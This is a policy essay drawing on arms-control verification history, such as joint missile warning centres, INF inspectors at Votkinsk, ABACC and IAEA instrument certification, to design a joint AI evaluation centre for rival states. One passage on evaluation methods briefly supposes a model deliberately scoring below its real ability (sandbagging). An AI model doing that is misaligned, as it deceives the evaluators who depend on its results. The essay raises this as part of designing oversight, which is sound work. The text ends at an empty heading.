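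The United States and Russia had to open the centre before 2000, because experts feared that date errors in old software could make a warning system report missiles that did not exist. Leaders on either side would then have only six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Russia withdrew from the project when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 and returned late that summer after much American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000). *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reported that the two defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September. The centre began work at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado on 30 December.

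The centre cost $4.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. If a missile took off, they would share the time, place and direction of launch, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. A secure telephone line connected the centre to Moscow. The crews saw Russian forces fire three short-range missiles into Chechnya, but there was no false alarm at the New Year. The centre was due to close on 15 January.

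The two sides did not share control equally. Russia refused to contribute any electronic data, so all of it came from the United States. Some analysts suspected that Russia wanted to hide how far its warning system had decayed. Russia had also proposed hosting American officers in Moscow, but later dropped the idea.

### A joint centre that never opened

On 4 June 2000 the two governments agreed to build a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each country would appoint a head, with equal rights in running the center, and pay half the costs. Neither could display its national symbols on the outside wall.

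The staff list was much less balanced, with 16 Americans and 81 Russians, 50 of whom were security staff. The two heads were to manage them jointly, but the Americans needed Russian visas even to reach the building, so Russia could have kept them out in a serious dispute.

The memorandum took effect at once, and the centre was supposed to open 365 days later. But the negotiators put off settling taxes and customs duties until they had defined the centre's design, and they left a joint commission to work out who would pay for any damage. Construction could not start until the liability agreements were in force.

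A year later the project was stuck on both. According to Fox News (2015), Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar in 2001 that Russia insisted that the United States pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. American officials did not want to set a precedent for their projects elsewhere. The centre had also lost momentum because of the change of president. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* says George W. Bush's inauguration "effectively suspended the project".

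In 2006 the two governments settled liability for another joint project, the disposal of weapons plutonium, and American officials hoped to use the same solution for the centre. By then the United States was planning to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. Two Russian officials said in April 2007 that the centre's fate depended on those interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* (2007). Russia did not want to reveal details of its warning system to a country that was building missile defences nearby.

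The lawyers kept negotiating anyway, and a leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes their work in unusual detail. Asked what damage they had in mind, the Americans gave the examples of a drunken visitor wrecking a computer, an accident in the car park, and a design fault that worsens the effects of a terrorist attack on neighbours. The Russian negotiators provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other, and accepted a qualified waiver for American officials. They would not extend these protections to American contractors, who in their view should buy insurance and be subject to Russian law. The head of the Russian team said his ministry could not justify immunity for private firms to the Russian parliament.

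Tax seemed easier, but nobody at the meeting could settle it because, a Russian colonel explained, the wording was a matter for the Finance Ministry. He also wanted the exemption to cover "necessary" equipment instead of "any" equipment, which would have allowed disputes over what qualified. The United States proposed further talks on tax in Moscow for 6 or 7 August, according to Scoop's *U.S.-Russia Jdec Experts Meetings*. The war in Georgia, which began on 7 August, halted negotiations on a wider agreement for joint defence technology, as well as NATO's work with Russia on missile defence, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021).

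Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the idea in 2009. Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, reported that the centre was still unrealised after 12 years because tax and liability issues, and then Russian objections to missile defence, had held it up. The memorandum was due to expire in June 2010, after ten years, unless the two sides extended it. In March 2014, after Russian forces seized Crimea, the Pentagon suspended all contacts between the two militaries.

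### Was it the lawyers or the politicians?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the failure to disputes over liability and tax. That is clearly right for the first few years, because the memorandum banned construction until the liability agreements were in force. Similar disputes also damaged other projects. The National Academy of Sciences says the two countries cancelled a joint satellite programme in 2004, reportedly because they could not negotiate a satisfactory agreement.

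But the plutonium settlement suggests that the legal problem was solvable. The Arms Control Association describes the plutonium project as more contentious than the missile centre, yet the governments still reached a legal agreement on it. They had less reason to make that effort for the missile centre, which Moscow increasingly regarded as a security risk. Most likely, the legal gaps kept the building empty long enough for a series of political crises to disrupt the project. A dispute over Yugoslavia had also interrupted work on the Colorado centre, but both sides resumed talks because they faced a fixed deadline.

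The Colorado centre also avoided many of the legal problems. It was temporary and stood on an existing American base, and the United States supplied all the data. With only one success and one failure to compare, it is hard to know which of these advantages mattered most. Still, the two cases suggest that rivals can set up a modest, temporary centre quickly, and that a permanent one needs its legal terms in place before anyone announces an opening date.

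Even a finished centre in Moscow might have been of little use. At the 2001 seminar, Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that Russian officers would not rely on American data during a crisis, and that the United States should help Russia repair its own warning system instead. Like Sheehan, he favoured strengthening each country's own safeguards before building something shared. Forden's objection would apply to a joint AI centre whenever one side had to trust data from the other that it could not check. The objection would be weaker if both sides could check how the machines produced each result.

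### What the founding agreement should settle

If rival states put an AI centre in a third state, they have to agree terms with the host as well as with each other. The Moscow memorandum shows what can go wrong.

*Immunities.* The United States and Russia agreed that Americans at the centre who were on the embassy's list would have the same protection as its administrative and technical staff. Their memorandum did not bar the Russian authorities from entering the building. For an AI centre, the machines and storage devices matter at least as much as the people, so the host should promise not to search, seize or copy them. It is a bad sign if the host offers to protect diplomats but not the server room. The host should also let approved staff in and out without deciding each case separately.

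*Liability.* The agreement has to cover claims between the governments, claims against their staff, their contractors and the host, and claims over a leaked model. If the governments waive all claims against each other, a company whose model leaks may have nobody to sue, so its own government would need to promise compensation before the company hands anything over. Protection from liability should last as long as the centre does. An American agreement with Russia on securing nuclear materials expired in June 2013, partly because Moscow no longer wanted to shield the US government and its contractors from liability (Guarino, 2014, *U.S. Nuclear Security Efforts in Russia Stalled Amid Ongoing Ukraine Crisis*). A clause that leaves liability for later is a warning sign, particularly if the parties can't build the centre until liability is settled.

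*Customs and export licences.* The host should exempt the centre's equipment from tax in terms that its customs officers cannot reinterpret, because a signed exemption may not be enough. According to a cable published by Scoop, a Russian decree raised doubts about the tax status of grants from the International Science and Technology Center, which supported former Soviet scientists. The Center's other member governments had to insist that the decree did not apply. Negotiators should worry if the host's finance ministry has not sent anyone to the talks.

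Export licences for chips need equal care. The Moscow agreement left every transfer of technology subject to each country's export laws, and similar rules had already stopped the American seismic station at Obninsk. The licence should cover replacements for the whole term, because AI chips often fail and a centre licensed only for its first delivery would run down within a few years. If officials insist on approving each shipment separately, they can quietly close the centre by withholding approval. The licence should also forbid anyone to pass the chips on without the supplier's written consent, as the Moscow memorandum did.

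Taxes can make equal contributions unequal. Suppose two countries each contribute $10 million, and the one hosting the centre charges the other 20 per cent tax on its contribution. The other country has then paid $12 million and the host, after collecting the tax, only $8 million. In the 2008 talks an American lawyer raised a similar worry about taxing contractors. Both governments had also made their payments subject to the availability of funds. If either legislature has to approve the money every year, a single hostile vote could end the project, so it would be safer to put several years' running costs into a joint account before the centre opens.

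*Closure.* Either government could end the Moscow agreement with six months' notice, and each would still own the equipment it had supplied. The memorandum did not explain how they would empty the building. An AI centre needs an agreed order of steps for closing: stop the tests, wipe the machines while both sides watch, return or destroy the hardware, and let the staff leave. It also needs a version of this procedure that takes minutes, because a state that fears an attack won't wait six months. A first centre could follow the Colorado example and open with a fixed closing date, and both sides could rehearse the shutdown while they are still on good terms. If either side or the host refuses to rehearse, the others should ask what it hopes to keep after the centre closes.

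## Staffing the facility with people from both sides

A joint centre needs people from both countries on site at all hours, because neither state can be sure what happens to the machines when its own staff are away. The United States and the Soviet Union kept such a watch at two missile plants from 1988, and Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a shared agency since 1992. AI evaluators can also learn the rival's secrets and remember them when they go home, a problem these countries largely avoided.

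### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one such missile, the SS-20, at a plant in the closed city of Votkinsk. The plant still made the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage, so the Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20 left in an SS-25 canister. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the US inspection agency's official history, says that the Soviet Union received matching inspection rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, for reciprocity. That plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

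Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors outside the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not go inside, but they watched the exits, patrolled the fence and measured any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk, they could also have a missile canister opened eight times a year.

The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, let each government propose up to 200 of its own citizens for this work. The other government had 20 days to review the names and could reject anyone without giving a reason. With 200 names for 30 places, a state could lose most of its candidates and still send a full team. Each side also had reason to avoid frivolous vetoes, because the other could veto its candidates in return.

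The inspected party could have an approved inspector removed if it determined that the person had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory or had been expelled from it. It made this determination alone, and the other side had to withdraw the inspector immediately.

The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, the same day 22 Soviet inspectors arrived in Utah. At first, a shift at Votkinsk had a duty officer and three inspectors, who watched the road and railway out of the plant and walked its 4.7-kilometre fence. They always worked in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement, and at least two members of any team had to speak the host's language.

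Most of the Americans soon came from a private contractor, Hughes Technical Services, because the inspection agency had instructions to keep its own staff small. Hughes supplied 23 of the 30, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, mostly treated sports injuries. Like every other inspector, she also worked 12-hour shifts at the monitors several times a week. The team lived on two and a half acres. Inspectors had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave, the hosts often refused, and escorts came on every outing. Sanders still called it "the adventure of all adventures" shortly before her second Christmas there.

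The Soviet inspectors in Utah worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals. They lived at their own government's expense in a new apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. Local clubs sent them so many invitations that their team chief had to choose which to accept. American escorts drove them to events but did not let them visit private homes.

Team leaders rotated quickly. Two American colonels swapped command at Votkinsk every three or four weeks for the first 16 months. Soviet leaders in Utah usually stayed about two months, and one, Anatoly Samarin, had begun his fourth tour by May 1991. Short tours give the host's intelligence service less time to influence any one leader, and bringing the same leaders back preserves their experience.

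The protocol gave resident inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats. The host could not prosecute them unless their own government waived their immunity, and it could not enter their living quarters or read their papers. START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, gave inspectors and resident monitors the personal inviolability of diplomats, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the host could not arrest them. An AI centre could copy the protection from arrest but not the protection of papers, because an inspector could then leave with a rival's secrets in a notebook. It would do better to allow unrestricted searches of belongings, as the Joint Verification Experiment did.

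Inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant for leisure with their escorts' permission, but could not do business for personal profit in the host country. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that friendships and even marriages still formed between the two sides. The protocol did not restrict later employment. George Connell, one of the two colonels at Votkinsk, became a vice president of the arms company Raytheon and oversaw its work on an American programme to reduce the threat from former Soviet weapons.

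The protocol required inspectors to keep what they learned secret even after their job ended, but they owed this duty to their own government, which could release them from it. They were free to tell that government everything they had seen. This did little harm at a factory gate, where inspectors learned the length and diameter of a missile stage but not how to build one.

Most of the friction concerned equal treatment, apart from a serious dispute in 1990 over CargoScan, an American X-ray scanner. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, so the American colonels flew there to see the conditions. Reciprocity made small problems more complicated, but it also gave each host a reason to treat its guests decently. A single AI centre in a third country would lack this safeguard unless both states had about the same number of people there.

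### How Argentina and Brazil share inspectors

In 1991, Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that they did. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), a commission of four, two from each country, governs the agency. Twelve officers, six from each country, run it from Rio de Janeiro, and the two most senior swap the top job every year. In 2024 the agency could call on 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine part-time inspectors, who otherwise worked in their own countries' nuclear industries. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants.

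In *Afternoon Session*, a mid-1990s talk from the Institute for Science and International Security, Marco Marzo explained how the agency chose inspectors. Marzo was a Brazilian officer who later became the agency's Secretary. The governments suggested names, the commission approved a list, and the agency's officers picked people from it for each inspection. They tried to pair a specialist in nuclear accounting with someone who knew how to design or operate that kind of plant. The accounting specialist checked the books and measurements, while the plant expert looked for undeclared changes to the design.

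Borrowing inspectors from industry creates a risk of capture, where inspectors go easy on the people they inspect. ABACC says it has Brazilians inspect Argentine facilities and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones to keep the results impartial. This arrangement gives inspectors a reason to be strict, because a Brazilian who overlooks a secret Argentine weapons programme puts Brazil in danger. Marzo said the inspectors felt this responsibility keenly. The agency also paid its officers about twice the normal salary for similar work, partly to make them independent.

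Surprise inspections needed a further precaution, because the agency's staff could have warned their home country. When the Argentine planning officer wanted to inspect a Brazilian enrichment plant, he told Marzo only that it would happen within about four weeks, and Marzo learned nothing more until it was over. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects plants in both countries and has to reach its own conclusions, so a secret deal between Argentina and Brazil would have to escape its notice too.

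A commission split two against two could easily deadlock, but the officers can send inspectors without the commission approving each team, and the yearly swap avoids arguments over who should be in charge. Serious problems reach politicians quickly. When a plant operator once refused to give inspectors some information, they reported that they could not reach a conclusion. The agency's Secretary faxed all four commissioners, one of whom told his foreign minister, who told the president. The agency had the information within a week.

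This worked because the president wanted the inspection to succeed. Marzo said he did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad. Argentines also needed no visa for Brazil, which made surprise visits much easier than they would be between the United States and China. The agency found no evidence of a breach in 2023 or 2024, so its recent record can't show whether equal numbers from each country would work if one accused the other of cheating. Rivals could still copy the yearly swap and the rule that nobody learns the date of a surprise inspection in their own country beforehand.

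### Whom could Washington and Beijing send?

Both countries would struggle to nominate people who both understand advanced AI and have their own government's trust. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes a gap between expertise and authority on both sides. The US government's largest group of AI evaluators works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power over model releases. America's nuclear weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

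A government's vetting of its own people may exclude more candidates than the rival's veto does. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. If having worked at a leading AI company disqualifies candidates, few experienced evaluators will be left.

Each state will probably object to candidates from the other's intelligence agencies, but it can't expect to identify all of them. Both delegations to the Joint Verification Experiment included people from intelligence agencies. The states would be prudent to assume that some of the staff are spies and to design the work so that those spies learn as little as possible.

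### How many people one post needs

A continuous presence takes a lot of inspectors' time. In Brazil, ABACC's inspectors carried out 59 inspections in 2023 and 60 in 2024, but the days they spent at the plants rose from 181 to 387, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) and the report for the following year. The days rose mainly because inspectors had to watch a transfer of spent fuel at one power station almost continuously from April to September.

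Suppose an AI centre has one control room, and two people from each country must be there at all times so that nobody is alone with the machines or with the rival's staff. A week has 168 hours, so each country must cover 2 × 168 = 336 hours. A person who works 40 hours a week, and is available for three-quarters of the year after leave, illness, training and travel, covers an average of 30 hours a week. Each country therefore needs 336 ÷ 30 = 11.2 people, or 12 in practice, for a total of 24.

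The number of staff needed depends heavily on the assumptions. With only one person from each country on duty, 12 people would be enough in total, but each would be easier to bribe or threaten. Preparation and reporting can also take more time than the example allows. ABACC paid its inspectors for about 1,200 days in 2024, and they spent 543 of those days, or 45 per cent, at the plants. At that rate, each country would need 19 people for the control room.

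These figures exclude cooks, medical staff, interpreters and repair technicians, although such people also took shifts at Votkinsk. They also include no spare staff in case of a dispute. If a rival expelled three of a country's 12 people, the other nine would cover only 270 of the 336 hours. Under the 1987 protocol, a replacement could wait 30 days for a visa. Each country should therefore have several approved substitutes who already hold visas.

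### What evaluators take home in their heads

An evaluator who studies a rival's model closely enough to judge it may learn something that helps to build a better one, and the two sides can't wipe a person's memory after a test as they can a machine's. Nobody could memorise a model's weights, which fill terabytes, but a training method that took a company months to find might fit into a few sentences, as might a dangerous answer about a biological weapon.

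*Verification for International AI Governance* considers a range of solutions. At one end, software runs the whole check and no human sees anything secret. This is the safest option for a test with a clear right answer, provided both sides have examined the software. It is much weaker when a model does something nobody foresaw, or when the model may be deliberately scoring below its real ability (sandbagging), since it may take an expert to notice that wrong answers look deliberate.

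At the other end, human assessors examine the secret material and send out a single bit, such as yes or no, for each judgement. They also accept a ban on certain jobs afterwards, or a period of isolation. The one-bit rule tightly limits what they can send out during a test, since 200 judgements carry only 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text. An assessor willing to give false verdicts could still smuggle out a short message, so it would be wise to have two people judge each case separately and to investigate any disagreement.

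The bigger problem comes when the assessors go home. A job ban relies on the assessor's own government to enforce it, and that government may want the secret. A Chinese or American assessor could obey a ban on working for any AI company and still spend an afternoon briefing one at home, and the other country would have little chance of finding out. Job bans make more sense for assessors from neutral countries that have no leading AI developer.

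Isolating staff doesn't require the same trust, but it protects secrets only until the isolation ends. That might be enough for a training method that competitors will discover within a year. Knowledge of how to make a weapon stays dangerous, so humans should not see that material at all if software can assess it.

A centre could probably fill posts that require isolation for weeks or a few months. The inspectors at Votkinsk accepted close confinement, some of them for more than a year, although they could telephone their embassy and take any job they liked afterwards. It would be much harder to get people to accept a long ban on working elsewhere after leaving. The best evaluators have skills that AI companies want, and after two years away from a field that changes every month, much of their knowledge would be out of date. ABACC's inspectors are useful because they go back to working in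 nuclear plants, and a job ban would give up that benefit. The most likely recruits for an AI centre would be government scientists and academics late in their careers, with full pay for as long as the ban lasted.

Only the few assessors who read secret material would have to accept isolation or a ban. The people who watch the control room can check doors, seals and logs without seeing a model's answers, so they need no special restrictions afterwards.

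### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies already let outside evaluators work among their staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

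OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Arrangements in which companies invite evaluators are a good way to learn how much access an evaluator needs and which secrets come up in practice, but they are much weaker evidence that rival states could do the same. A company agrees to the scope of the evaluation, gains credibility from a favourable report, and can go to court if an evaluator leaks a secret. Between rival states, the inspecting state picks the inspectors and might reward them for a leak, and the inspected state may have no court to turn to.

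The redaction rules would also have to change. A company's right to remove confidential details is reasonable when the evaluators can publish the rest, but a state that had broken an agreement could use the same right to delete the proof. Under the 1987 protocol, the inspected party could add written comments to the inspectors' monthly report but could not remove details from it, and each side kept a signed copy. For AI, the two governments could agree in advance on the kinds of technical detail that either may remove, and rule out any change to the verdict. They should not allow delays either, because a state could use the extra weeks to deploy a forbidden model.

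## Certifying measuring equipment to both sides

Inspectors at a joint centre would take much of their evidence from instruments, which both governments need to check. The inspecting party needs to check that the readings are true, which arms control specialists call authentication. The inspected party needs to check that the equipment records and transmits nothing beyond what the two sides agreed, which is called certification.

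The two checks have a lot in common. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to showing that equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing more. An extra function could be a transmitter that leaks secrets or a switch that forces a pass, and engineers search for both in much the same way. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, listed the design principles for each check and found them almost identical. Both sides want a simple, open design in which they can inspect every part, with no "black boxes" from the other side.

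Each side wants to be the last to inspect the equipment in private. If the inspecting party approves a meter and the inspected party then takes it away to search for transmitters, the inspecting party can no longer be sure the meter is accurate, because its rival could have added a switch. Reversing the order gives the inspected party the same worry. Brotz therefore treats whoever last had sole control of the equipment as its provider, even if that party bought it in a shop. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described the worst case, in which a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

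### How the IAEA approves an instrument

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear plants since 1962 and leaves instruments running in many of them between visits. Civilian plants have far fewer secrets than weapons laboratories, so the agency's procedure deals mostly with authentication.

Certification should start while the plant and the instrument are still being designed. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant where long cables ran from the sensors to the electronics that digitised the signal, without tamper-indicating conduit, a pipe that shows damage if someone breaks into it. The builders had to add several hundred metres of conduit afterwards, with sealed junction boxes along the way because cable can only be pulled through a limited length. Inspectors then had to check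 all those seals. Placing the electronics nearer the sensors would have avoided most of this work.

The IAEA's own experts or outsiders then review the equipment for vulnerabilities, assuming that the attacker is the plant operator with the state's help. According to *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), this attacker knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and probably has a copy to practise on. It may know of unpublished software flaws, and it can make an exact counterfeit of any casing it damages. It can also change the reading without touching the instrument, by putting shielding or a radioactive source near the detector.

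The IAEA can authorise the instrument for inspections only after this review. If a state or operator will share the instrument, the IAEA also needs an analysis of how they will use it, because an instrument that is secure when only inspectors use it may be easy to fool once the operator can see its data. According to the IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary, the authorisation covers specific cases of joint use, so approval for one arrangement does not carry over to another.

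Once installed, the instrument should sign its data as close to the sensor as possible. A digital signature is a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, so if anyone changes the data without the key, the signature no longer matches. Signed data can therefore travel through unprotected cables, and in at least one installation it crosses the host country's network and is stored on the host's computers. But the signature proves only that the data came from that sensor unaltered. If the operator has put a lead sheet in front of the sensor, the wrong reading will still carry a valid signature.

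For shared equipment, the last step is a joint-use arrangement, which the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve. The instrument stays under seal, and the operator may not open it without an inspector present. The IAEA approves and installs all software updates. It may also withhold readings until the operator has declared its own figures. Otherwise, if a tank held 100 kilograms of nuclear material and the instrument read 99 through ordinary error, the operator could see the reading, declare 99, and remove a kilogram.

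### What sharing costs, and when it works

Sharing equipment saves money, reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation and means the operator doesn't need duplicate equipment. Tolk and Zendel call it the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals as plants become more automated. They also warn that outsiders may doubt that the IAEA reached its conclusions independently, and that an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its data, can defeat it more easily. They add that the security measures may cost more than sharing saves, and that a broken instrument can go unrepaired until an inspector arrives.

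Operators sometimes respond to these restrictions by asking, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that operators trusted in this way could often alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA therefore has to treat its partner as a potential adversary unless its Director General orders otherwise.

When an instrument doesn't fully meet the requirements, the partners can agree on extra measures case by case. For example, the IAEA can use an untrusted operator's data as a consistency check without basing its conclusion on them. If a motion sensor triggers a camera, the designers can disguise the trigger signal so that the operator can't learn how much movement sets off the camera.

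Another option is to leave the operator's instrument alone and copy its output. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that branches off an exact copy of the data stream near the sensor, signs and encrypts it, and sends it to the inspectorate. Its developers field-tested it at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in England, and linked it to the data-collection software of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The operator keeps its readings and can repair its own equipment. However, an operator who tampers upstream of the branch sends the same false data to both sides.

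Finch and colleagues think this kind of sharing would suit a planned Swedish plant that will seal spent reactor fuel into canisters for permanent burial. Nobody can measure the fuel again once it is underground, so inspectors need an unbroken record of each canister. The plant's cranes and transporters will have to weigh and move the canisters anyway, and the data from this work are unlikely to be sensitive. An AI data centre also collects routine data of this sort, such as electricity use.

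### Measuring a warhead without seeing the reading

Weapons laboratories have the opposite problem, because the reading itself is secret. The radiation from a warhead carries information about how much nuclear material it contains and how that material is arranged. Researchers have therefore developed information barriers, which enclose the detector and its computer and show only agreed answers, usually as red or green lights.

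The barrier can either compare measurements of the object with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object's whole radiation pattern with a template recorded from a genuine warhead. Templates allow quicker measurements with simpler detectors, but somebody has to store the secret template safely.

In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on thresholds that would let inspectors check plutonium from weapons without learning its classified properties. One result was a method that tests for the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. The three partners began designing a machine called AVNG together. The United States paid for it and the Russian weapons institute in Sarov built it, according to Smith and MacArthur's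 *AVNG* (2019).

The institute demonstrated AVNG to American observers over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a room-sized machine with three lights: one for the presence of plutonium, one for a mass above 2 kilograms, and one for a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material. A 3.5-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.07 turned all three green. The lights were also correct for smaller sources, a source with a ratio of 0.25, and an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The machine shut down as designed when the operators opened a door in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power.

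The Americans saw all of this on video from a conference room in an open part of the site. They followed the work by telephone in the mornings and watched the recordings in the afternoons. To check that the recordings were new, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recordings. They also asked the operators to wave at the camera at set times, and once chose which source to measure next.

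These precautions were clever, but a baggage tag can't show what a circuit is doing. The demonstration was good evidence that the barrier worked and protected information, but much weaker evidence that a dishonest host could not have rigged it. The test was also easy. Every source had a known composition, and the operators simulated a classified object by filling in the groove that marked one container as unclassified. A fourth source, with 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, was exactly at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues don't describe measuring it.

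Russian visitors had somewhat better access at an American demonstration of a similar machine. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, they picked a sample for remeasurement and, after the operators shut the system down, examined the equipment up close with its designers. They still could not take the equipment home and dismantle it.

The Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years by the time AVNG worked. According to Shea, elections had brought new leaders to both countries, who decided "to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

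### Britain and Norway design one together

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In June 2009 they first field-tested two jointly designed information barriers at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, according to the UK government (2010). Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspector. The early device detected cobalt-60 as a stand-in for weapons material, so the Norwegians could work on every part of the design without learning anything about weapons.

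Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles in Britain in December 2010, and the inspection went badly. The two governments' *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts would not discuss how the weapon container was built or share the building plans. The Norwegian inspectors could not tell whether the hosts might "spoof" the measurement, so they never arrived at a suitable inspection strategy. Even a perfect instrument would not have helped them much, because they knew too little about the room it was in.

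The team also improved the barrier. In autumn 2012 they measured real plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested the new version against standard samples in 2014. To learn which kind of code an inspector could check more easily, they wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor runs. Assembly code is harder to read, but it removes the need to trust a compiler, the program that translates high-level code for the machine.

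Norway and the United Kingdom still call the barrier a research tool. They believe joint design helps build confidence, but say authenticating equipment and then guarding it takes a lot of time. They also found that a generic device may not suit a particular treaty, because the safety rules might forbid the battery or the timetable might leave too little time for the measurement.

### Picking one unit and dismantling another

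To get around the problem of the last private look, MacArthur and colleagues propose letting the inspecting party open units that should be identical to the one that will measure the secret object, but not that unit itself.

1. Both sides design the instrument together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The inspected party builds or receives several copies and certifies them in private.
3. The inspecting party picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The spares go into storage under joint seal.
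4. At home, the inspecting party takes its copy apart and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen unit on site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests used the same idea with two sets of equipment and the roles reversed.

The protection depends on the numbers. Suppose there are *N* copies, the inspected party has secretly altered *k* of them, and the inspecting party dismantles *m*. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the chance that at least one dismantled copy is an altered one is

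1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*).

The cheat works only if the unit in use is an altered one and all the dismantled copies are clean. The chance of that is

(*k*/*N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*).

With ten copies, three of them for dismantling, the results are as follows.

| Altered copies | Chance that dismantling reveals the cheat | Chance that the cheat works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
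| 2 | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

The cheat does best by altering two copies, but even then is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. Most governments would probably not take that risk if getting caught would end the agreement.

Dismantling more copies helps only a little, because a cheat who alters a single copy has a one in ten chance that the inspectors pick it for the measurement, however many of the other nine they dismantle. Dismantling all nine would lower the cheat's best chance of success only from 13.3 to 10 per cent. Getting well below 10 per cent requires making more copies as well as dismantling more. With 20 copies and nine dismantled, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

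All these figures assume that dismantling always reveals an alteration. If the laboratory would find a change only one time in ten, a cheat would do best to alter all ten copies. Dismantling three would then reveal the change just 27 per cent of the time, and the instrument in use would certainly be rigged. Random selection therefore protects against cheating only to the extent that the laboratory can recognise an altered unit, which is a serious limit for equipment containing modern chips.

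The inspecting party also has to guard the chosen unit inside its rival's building from the moment of selection. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practicalities are poorly understood. Testing on site is also awkward, because a realistic test of a warhead detector needs kilograms of the host's plutonium, and inspectors would find it hard to put a test source into the machine without the host knowing which source it is.

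Another paper, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, proposes that the inspected party provide the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspecting party provide the program that runs on it. Each side brings its own equipment to read the result. Neither side then supplies the whole machine, though each still has to check the other's part.

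### A processor from the 1970s

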